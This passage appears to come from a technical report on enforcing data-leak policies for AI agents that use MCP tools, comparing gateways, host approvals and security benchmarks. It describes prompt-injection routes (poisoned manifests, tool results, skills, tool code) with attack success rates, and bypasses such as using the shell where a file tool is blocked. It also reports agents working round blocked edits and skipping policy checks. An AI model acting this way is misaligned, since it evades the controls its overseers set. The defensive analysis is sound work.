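The drawback is approval fatigue, the tendency of people to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. The share of harmless flagged pairs that lead to a question rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. Suppose a company's agents make 100 calls to destructive tools and 2,000 to harmless flagged ones, distributed like the pairs in the study. The new default would require approval for about 55 more destructive calls and about 1,000 more harmless ones, or 18 harmless calls for each destructive one. The user would have wanted even most of the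 55 destructive calls. The company would also get questions about unflagged tools that merely lack annotations, which are common in the registry.

Many users would tell the host to stop asking for approval. 5ire, for example, lets users allow a tool once or always. An employee who chooses "always" for `send_email` after checking the March sales total has also approved any later email, even one containing the customer table. The study checked whether an approval step exists, not whether anyone reads the request, so the 5.4% is a best case.

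The example company would do better to ask employees less often and give them more information each time. A dialog reading "this message contains 300 rows from the customer table and is going to a supplier" gives the employee a specific decision to make. A host could show this dialog only if it tracked where the data came from, which none of the defaults in the study require.

### One policy for many hosts

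A company that uses several hosts can load the same policy files into all of them with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library, instead of configuring each one separately. The toolkit attaches to the extension points that agent frameworks already provide, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. It is available for Dify, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three of the hosts that have no approval step by default.

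Microsoft's toolkit scans tool definitions for hidden instructions before the model receives them. It then checks each call against the policy and inspects the result before passing it on. The toolkit accepts policies written in Cedar, in Rego (another policy language), or in ordinary configuration files.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load a policy, the toolkit allows every call, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Developers can prevent this by choosing strict mode, which requires a rule for every permitted action. Once a policy is loaded, the toolkit refuses a call if an error occurs while checking it.

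One of the toolkit's documented gaps is almost exactly the invented company's problem. If the policy allows both `read_database` and `send_slack_message`, an agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Microsoft suggests searching outgoing text for patterns that look like personal data. That might catch a list of email addresses, but it can't distinguish a customer's street address from one of the company's own. The toolkit also runs inside the application and doesn't isolate the application from the computer, so Microsoft recommends using containers and network rules as well.

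How much misuse a check at this point prevents depends on what it examines. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) took recorded tool calls, turned a fifth of the eligible ones into misuse, such as writing outside the permitted folder, and then replayed the calls through a policy layer in 225 runs. Checking only argument types or tool names blocked none of the misuse. Adding limits on argument values and on the number of calls blocked 59.7%, and adding approvals and the removal of secrets from results raised the share to 68.1%.

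Task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7% between the loosest and strictest settings. These figures are better evidence of which checks matter than of how much the checks would reduce task success in practice. Most of the misuse consisted of bad arguments to permitted tools, so a list of tool names was unlikely to catch it. A replayed script also can't try a different approach after a refusal, as an agent could.

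Google Cloud puts a rule in its own access control, outside the host. With the policy in Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, an administrator can block every MCP tool that isn't declared read-only, for one project or for a whole organisation. The central condition is a single line:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The first `false` is the value to assume when a tool has no declaration, so the rule fails closed. The rule names no specific tool, so it will also cover tools that Google or anyone else adds later. But this attribute works only in policies that deny access, so the rule can't send a call to a person for approval. If the invented company kept its database on Google Cloud, the rule would stop an agent from changing the customer table, but the agent could still read the table and email it through another firm's tool.

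### Tool names in headers

The July 2026 version of MCP made it easier to enforce rules at a gateway by putting some details of each request to a remote server in headers, separate from the message in the body. Every such request must now give its method in a header called `Mcp-Method`, and for a tool call, `Mcp-Name` gives the tool's name. The headers also carry any arguments that the server's author has marked for copying into them.

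Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute and block test machines from making any in a certain region. Before July, a gateway had to decrypt each request and parse its body to find the tool name and arguments. In his experience, most companies never wrote such rules. Now ordinary network equipment can apply them by comparing headers, as long as the server's author has marked the region.

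A dishonest client could write `search` in the header and `send_email` in the body. The gateway would allow the search, and the server would send the email. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the headers therefore requires servers to reject a request if its headers and body differ. Servers on older versions don't make this comparison, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that use an older version. Körbächer advises companies to add this rule straight away. He also warns that clients encode header values containing accented letters, so a rule about "São Paulo" won't match unless the gateway decodes the value first.

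Headers are of little use for the example policy. A gateway can see from them that a call uses `send_email`, but it still has to read the body for the recipient and the text. The headers also exist only for servers reached over the web, and a host that starts a tool server on the employee's computer normally communicates with it directly.

### Rules about earlier calls, without sessions

Before the July version removed sessions, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client included in every later request. Servers that need to remember something between calls now use identifiers such as a shopping cart ID. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) calls these state handles.

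The specification doesn't discuss what this means for policies that depend on the history *h*, so what follows is inference. A gateway serves many employees and conversations at once. To apply "ask before an outside email if this conversation has read customer records", it has to know which calls belong to the same conversation, and MCP no longer has an identifier for that. It could group the calls in other ways, but each has a weakness:

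- If it groups calls by the employee's login, it mixes separate conversations. A query in one window would hold up a harmless email in another.
- If it groups them by handle, it can link calls to the same server, such as two changes to one shopping cart. A database query and an email to a supplier would usually have no handle in common.
- If it groups them by trace identifier, it relies on the host. MCP now has standard fields for these identifiers, which engineers use to follow one piece of work through several systems. But a host might start a new trace for every message from the user, and would then separate a query from an email that follows one message later.

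The loss is limited. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that servers never had to issue session identifiers. A session also linked one client to one server, so the database query and the email would have had different identifiers unless a gateway presented all the tools as a single server. Still, people did use the identifiers to group calls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a team at the AI company Hugging Face first ran its server without sessions, then adopted session identifiers because it couldn't track which clients were making which calls.

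The host doesn't have this problem because it holds the whole conversation, so rules that depend on earlier steps are easiest to enforce there. A company that prefers a gateway could require its own hosts to send a conversation identifier with every call, but the gateway would have to refuse calls from any host that didn't.

### One gateway or an engine in every service

The case for a gateway is mostly practical. The company writes its rule once, applies it to every host that connects, and has a single log to search after an incident. The company also doesn't have to depend on the defaults of 41 hosts, most of which run tool calls without a person's approval.

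At an MCP developer conference in 2026, Michael Schwartz, who runs the identity software company Gluu, argued against checking calls only at the gateway. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports his argument that this implies all traffic behind the gateway is trustworthy. "Zero trust" security tries to avoid that assumption by requiring every system to check each request, wherever it comes from. Schwartz wants a policy engine in every service, each keeping its own log of decisions.

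His objection is sound, within limits. If a script on the company's network has a password for the mail service, it can send mail without passing through the gateway, and only a check at the mail service can stop it. The company can reduce this risk by having its services accept requests only from the gateway, but then anyone who takes over the gateway can reach them all. Schwartz acknowledges that his design has a drawback too, since its many engines produce many logs and people need better tools to make use of them.

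Separating writing a rule from running it resolves part of the disagreement. The company could write its policy once in Cedar, the language Schwartz favours, and give every service a copy, but it couldn't easily give every service the history. Unless data carry labels from one service to the next, only a host or gateway that handles both the query and the email can apply the managers' rule.

The services can enforce simpler rules that don't depend on history. The database could give the sales assistant an account that can read monthly totals but not customers' names and addresses. If the gateway failed or somebody bypassed it, an injected instruction could still make the assistant send any number of emails, but they couldn't expose the customer table.

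## Do tool-use benchmarks show whether a policy holds across tools?

A company that has written its rule and chosen where to enforce it still needs evidence that the rule holds whichever tool the agent uses. Tool-use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, provide only limited evidence of this. They vary the task, the attack or the model, but none of the well-known ones keeps a single policy in place while changing the tool the agent could use to violate it.

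### Competence, written policies and mistakes

Some benchmarks test only whether an agent can get work done with many tools. *MCP-Bench* (2025) connects agents to 28 working MCP servers with 250 tools and sets 104 tasks with vague instructions. Fixed rules and a language model judge score the results. Even the best models of the time had trouble picking the right tool among irrelevant ones and planning long tasks. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) sets 95 everyday tasks and provides 527 tools on 70 servers. *MCP-Universe* (2025) checks the format of an agent's answers and their accuracy on both fixed facts and changing ones, such as current prices. An agent could get full marks on these benchmarks even if it sent customer data to a stranger while completing a task.

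The tau-bench family is closer to what the company needs. The agent works for a business such as an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a written policy, for instance on which bookings a customer may cancel. Its pass<sup>k</sup> measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of *k* trials. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, and the trials are independent, pass<sup>4</sup> is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. This is useful for a safety rule, because an agent in daily use has many chances to break it. But all *k* trials use the same tools, so pass<sup>k</sup> measures how consistent an agent is with those tools only.

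Recent tests of FORGE on τ²-Bench, a later member of the family, show that agents make mistakes even without an attacker. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE blocked 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline trials, and 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 shop trials. In 85 of these calls, the agent had skipped a required check or hadn't obtained the customer's consent. In 71, the booking or order didn't qualify for the change, or the agent gave a reason for cancelling that the customer hadn't confirmed. Agents still succeeded in about 80% of the trials with a blocked call.

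A benchmark that scores only the outcome can miss cases where an agent bypasses a policy check. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) cites a study, *Near-Miss*, in which agents did this and still reached the right final state.

ToolEmu (2024) tests for harm that agents cause by mistake. A language model simulates each tool's results, so testers can try a dangerous tool without building it. This makes tools easy to add, and a tester could in principle include five that can each leak the same record. But ToolEmu was designed to find many kinds of risk and doesn't compare tools under one rule. Its original results are now only of historical interest.

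### Injected instructions

AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), both from 2024, test resistance to prompt injection. AgentDojo combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions and checks whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. Its early scores are out of date, since the recent models in Zhou and colleagues' tests resisted every attack on its Slack tasks even without a policy.

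Guards, which are models that approve or block each call an agent proposes, also do well on AgentDojo. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested eleven of them on recorded AgentDojo steps. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98% of the unsafe steps and wrongly blocked 1% of the safe ones, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 caught 99% and wrongly blocked 8%. Scores this high leave little room for AgentDojo's published attacks to distinguish good guards from better ones.

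AgentDojo and ASB define violations by attackers' goals rather than by a company policy. Each attack has its own forbidden outcome, so the scoring would not flag an assistant that mailed the customer list to a supplier at an employee's request.

### Deceptive manifests

MCPTox tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the tool descriptions of real servers. Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) compare benchmarks in *MCP-SafetyBench* and list MCPTox as covering 11 types of attack but no tasks with several steps. MCP-SafetyBench covers 20 types in 245 cases, in areas from financial analysis to web search. Each case adds one attack to a task from MCP-Universe. Three-quarters of the attacks are on the server side, such as an altered manifest, and the rest are in the host or the user's request. In one case, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but an altered manifest makes the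 agent look up Tesla. For each case, one program checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether the attack worked.

The published scores, from 2025, cover 13 models, including GPT-5. Attacks succeeded in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt lowered the average success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

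Models that completed more tasks also tended to be vulnerable to more attacks. Zong and colleagues suggest that a model trained to carry out instructions precisely will carry out malicious ones too. Another possible explanation is that an agent too weak to finish the user's task is often too weak to finish the attacker's. Thirteen models are too few to decide between these explanations.

The overall average hides large differences between attacks. Attacks in the host succeeded 82% of the time, and one of them, a forged identity, worked every time against all 13 models. Most kinds of tool poisoning succeeded only 19% of the time. An attacker who can choose the method would pick one that succeeds more often than the average. However, the 82% is partly due to the test set-up, because someone who can alter the host has already bypassed any defence in the model or the host's policy engine.

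### Checking each run against a formula

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, address the more basic problem of how a benchmark can determine what an agent did. In their example, an agent editing a document runs a script called `audit.py`. The script secretly creates a folder it has no right to create, and a later step deletes the folder. The log shows only that the script ran, and the final files show no trace of the folder, so a scorer that checks only these would pass the run.

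Their benchmark, RAS-Eval, works like this:

1. Each requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens when. In LTL, G means "at every moment" and O means "now or at some earlier moment".
2. During the run, small monitoring programs record every tool call and result. They also check the facts that the formulas mention, such as whether a certain file exists.
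3. Another program turns the run into a timeline that shows when each of these facts was true.
4. A model checker, which is a program that tests formulas against a system, determines whether the timeline satisfies each formula.

The invented company's policy could look like this:

G (*records outside* → O *approved*)

A rule might require that whenever customer records have reached an outside machine, a person has approved the transfer by then. This rule names no tool, so it would apply equally to an email, a gist or a shell command. As written, one approval would permit every later leak, so a usable version would have to match each approval to a message. The scoring rules of older benchmarks couldn't express such a requirement. According to Fu and colleagues, ASB's rules can refer only to single events, and AgentDojo's only to single events and the final state.

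RAS-Eval has 200 ordinary tasks, 800 attack tasks and 526 working tools. Language models wrote most of the material. The researchers spot-checked the 956 formulas for the ordinary tasks and revised 128 of them. The attacks use instructions in a tool's results or description, or code hidden in the tool itself or in a downloaded "skill" (a package of instructions and scripts).

A low attack rate can simply mean that the agent does very little. With five of the eight hosts tested, the small model Mistral-Small-3.2 had an attack rate of zero on the skill tasks, but it also completed none of them. RAS-Eval therefore has a combined score. Let *u<sub>i</sub>* be the share of task *i*'s requirements that the agent met, and let *a<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The secure completion rate over *n* tasks is

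SCR = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) *u<sub>i</sub>*,

so an agent gets credit only for work done without a successful attack. Mistral's score on those skill tasks was zero.

The current version tests eight models. These are the attack success rates for three of them in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

| Model | Tool results | Tool descriptions | Skill code | Tool code | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
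| GLM-5.2 | 5.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 100% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.5% | 73.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 93.8% |

The 100% figures are weak evidence of the models' judgement, because a model normally can't read a tool's code. GLM-5.2's overall rate also varied with the host, from 37.6% with Hermes Agent to 66.6% with AutoGen.

The comparison between models isn't entirely fair. A language model refined the attacks by testing them on three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not GLM-5.2, so DeepSeek faced attacks that had already worked on it.

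No defence covered all four routes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a program that warned about suspicious text cut the success rate of attacks through tool results from 90% to 29.5%, but attacks through tool code still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Scanning and repairing code before the run stopped every attack through tool code, but left the success rate of attacks through tool results at about 90%.

The best evidence for the scoring method is that removing parts of it makes it miss attacks, even though they do just as much damage. When the researchers checked only the final state of the computer, the measured success rate of skill attacks dropped from 94.5% to 20%. When they checked only the record of tool calls, it dropped to 7%, and the rate for code hidden in tools dropped from 100% to zero.

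Language models were also unreliable judges. The researchers edited the logs in ways that didn't affect what the agent had done, such as adding a sentence claiming the run was safe. A judging model changed its security verdict at least once in 25% of runs, and a judging agent that could inspect the files did so in 41%. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, as one would expect, because its formulas don't depend on that text.

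RAS-Eval still doesn't answer the company's question. Each attack has its own forbidden effects, and the formulas cover only those. RAS-Eval varies the model, the host and the attack, while the company would want to vary the tool. But the formulas could be used in a test that varies the tool.

### Simulated tools and small tool sets

Scores can also fail to carry over to real use because a benchmark's tools aren't realistic. Fu and colleagues found that some tools from existing collections were only descriptions, with no working code, so the researchers had to write the code. A tool without working code can't have a hidden side effect. RAS-Eval uses local stand-ins for services such as banks and hotels.

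*SafeClawBench* (2026) compares what models agree to in text with what they do with working tools in a sandbox. In 291 cases, the text check found nothing wrong, but the matching task caused harm in the sandbox. The two tests followed different procedures, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

Small tool sets make enforcement look easier than it is. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives its agents five tools in each of four fields, such as finance and healthcare, and checks each tool for forbidden calls with its own rule. Writing 20 of these checks by hand is manageable, but a check tied to one tool can't detect the same effect when another tool causes it.

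The shell is often the most important tool that a benchmark omits, because without it the benchmark can't detect whether an agent can do through the shell what a rule blocks in another tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how coding agents handle files, classified 147 user reports of failed safeguards. In 77 of them, rules for the agent's built-in tools didn't cover shell commands, so an agent blocked from deleting a file could, for example, still delete it with `rm`.

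### Fixed attacks and defences tuned to the test

An attacker can adapt a published attack to a particular model. When Fu and colleagues kept the attackers' goals the same and let a language model rework the attacks against GLM-5.2, the success rate rose substantially on three of the four routes. The fourth, tool code, was already at or near 100%. The low scores in the table above are therefore partly due to using attacks that nobody had adapted to that model.

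Agents also adapt, and Ray (2026) argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once a block changes what an agent tries next, scores from recorded calls need not predict results in live use. This limits what replay tests like Sigdel and Baral's can show. Sigdel and Baral also acknowledge that their policies may fit their chosen tools and test cases too closely.

A defence can be fitted to the benchmark that tests it. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks made through conversation, includes a defence made of hand-written checks for every tool that changes something. The checks come from the benchmark's own policy document, and a program tries them on the benchmark's known safe actions before the evaluation starts. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but a good score shows only that careful people can cover a known set of tools.

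In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took recorded tool calls in JSON, the format most guards are trained on, and rewrote each one as a line of Python and as a shell command. They kept the user's request, the earlier steps and the call's effect the same. TS-Guard, a guard trained on JSON calls, wrongly blocked 8% of safe AgentDojo steps when the calls were in JSON and 29% when they were shell commands. On ASB, the benchmark TS-Guard's designers had used, the increase was 38 percentage points.

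Three of the other four specialised guards had similar or larger increases on AgentDojo, while StepGuard and the leading general-purpose models barely changed. The unstable guards mostly blocked more legitimate work rather than letting more harm through. That is the safer way to fail, but a company would probably switch off a guard that blocked three safe calls in ten. A 40-line program removed the problem by turning the commands back into JSON. This worked only because the researchers had written the commands in a reversible form, and an agent's own scripts wouldn't be as easy to convert.

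### Does any benchmark change only the tool?

| Benchmark | What counts as failure | What changes between cases |
|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Bench*, LiveMCPBench, MCP-Universe | an unfinished task | the task |
| tau-bench family | a wrong outcome under a written policy | the customer's request |
| ToolEmu | harm by mistake | the task and the simulated tools |
| AgentDojo, ASB | the attacker's goal comes about | the task and the attack |
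| MCPTox, MCP-SafetyBench | the attacker's goal comes about | the task and the attack |
| RAS-Eval | a forbidden effect, defined for each attack | the task, the attack, the model and the host |

The tau-bench family keeps both the written policy and the tools fixed within each business. Six searches of research preprints found no 2026 benchmark that gives an agent several tools that can each cause the same forbidden effect, holds the policy constant and reports a result for each tool. The searches didn't cover company websites or unpublished tests, so such a benchmark may exist.

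Several studies do part of this. *ToolRosetta* varies how a call is written, but it tests guards rather than agents and never runs the calls. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tests a policy engine for file operations with pairs of cases. The engine must give the same decision when the same effect is written in different ways, and different decisions when the same wording has different effects. He also planted 50 faults in the engine to check his test cases, which caught 46. This is a good way to check a test, but no agent was choosing the route. The *Metis* experiment, with five routes to the same change of state, also had a suitable design but only ten cases.

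Other studies test agents but vary something narrower than the tool. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) has an agent work for one hotel and changes only the arguments that the agent's database tool accepts. It then checks the server's log to see whether the tool returned another hotel's data. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model that has tools with one that can only reply in text, using the same policy and prompts, on the single task of transferring funds.

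Experiments give good reason to expect differences between tools. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks are built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refuses can go through the shell. They tested whether boundaries hold, but didn't measure how often agents cross them. How a tool is described can also matter. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that describing tools to a model in the usual schema format makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

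### The average and the weakest tool

The following numbers are invented. Suppose five tools can each send a customer record out of the company. A policy engine blocks every forbidden call through four of them, but only 40% of those through the fifth. The average is

(100% + 100% + 100% + 100% + 40%) / 5 = 88%.

An agent that finds the fifth tool faces a block rate of only 40%. If it tries three different calls there, and the results are independent, at least one gets through 94% of the time. The average block rate would be right only for an agent that chose tools at random, whereas the coding agents in Lim and Neo's tests usually found a way round a blocked edit. The average is also easy to inflate, because adding five more tools that are always blocked would raise it to 94% without making the company any safer.

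*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) measured a similar gap with real tools. Fifteen language models wrote manifests for 114 tools from four MCP servers, stating where each tool's data may go. The manifests blocked 89% of attempts to send confidential data out, but nine of the 15 models left at least one route open.

In a simulation where 8% of the entries for confidential sources were wrong, the engine blocked 92% of attempts regardless of the number of tools. If mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one open route rose from 22% with ten tools to 99% with 200. Real mistakes clustered by author, as would be expected if an engineer misunderstood a whole service. With the clustering Karunanithi measured when the models were shown the policy, the chance for 200 tools fell to 35%.

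In this study, a set of tools counts as vulnerable if an open route exists, whether or not an agent would ever find it. The results also depend on who writes the manifests. In a smaller trial with 19 sensitive sources, three leading commercial models granted no excess permissions once they were given the policy.

The same trial shows why a test has to cover every outbound channel. Even with the policy supplied, the 15 models allowed too much in 99 of 285 decisions, but only 24 of those allowed unrestricted network access. The other 75 involved only email or temporary files, so a test limited to web requests would have missed them.

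### What a test across tools would involve

For the invented company, a test could go as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the customer records, the user's request and whether anybody has approved it.
2. Choose tools that can all deliver the same record to an outside test account, such as `send_email`, `post_message`, `create_gist`, `run_shell` and a file-sharing tool. Switch the policy engine off and confirm that each one works, because a broken tool would look perfectly safe.
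3. Send scripted calls through each tool, to test the engine without the agent's choices getting in the way.
4. Run the agent with one of the five tools at a time, then with all five, to find out where it turns after a refusal.
5. Repeat the runs with permitted messages, such as an approved record or the March sales total. Otherwise an engine that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
6. Check what arrived at the test account, and record separately what the agent attempted.
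7. Publish the block rate for every tool, with the lowest rate next to the average.

Step 6 records attempts separately because an agent that never tries a tool hasn't tested the block. In *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for measuring software work, testers told an agent that a tool was off limits and asked it to find a way round. The agent declined without making a call, which looked like a successful block. In the same project, a sandbox restricted the programs that the agent started but not the agent's own file tool. The check that had approved the sandbox ran inside it and so couldn't detect the gap.

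Testers should keep at least one tool secret from whoever writes the policy, so that the policy can't be tuned to every tool in the test. They will probably also overlook some routes around the policy. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) proposes having a language model list the sequences of calls that a set of tools allows and how each could go wrong, which might reveal some of the routes the testers missed.

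Estimating the lowest block rate among several tools takes many more runs than estimating the average, because the worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is. Suppose five tools each block 90% of forbidden calls, and testers try each tool ten times. In 78% of such tests, at least one tool will show a block rate of 80% or less. Even if a tool blocks every forbidden call in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.
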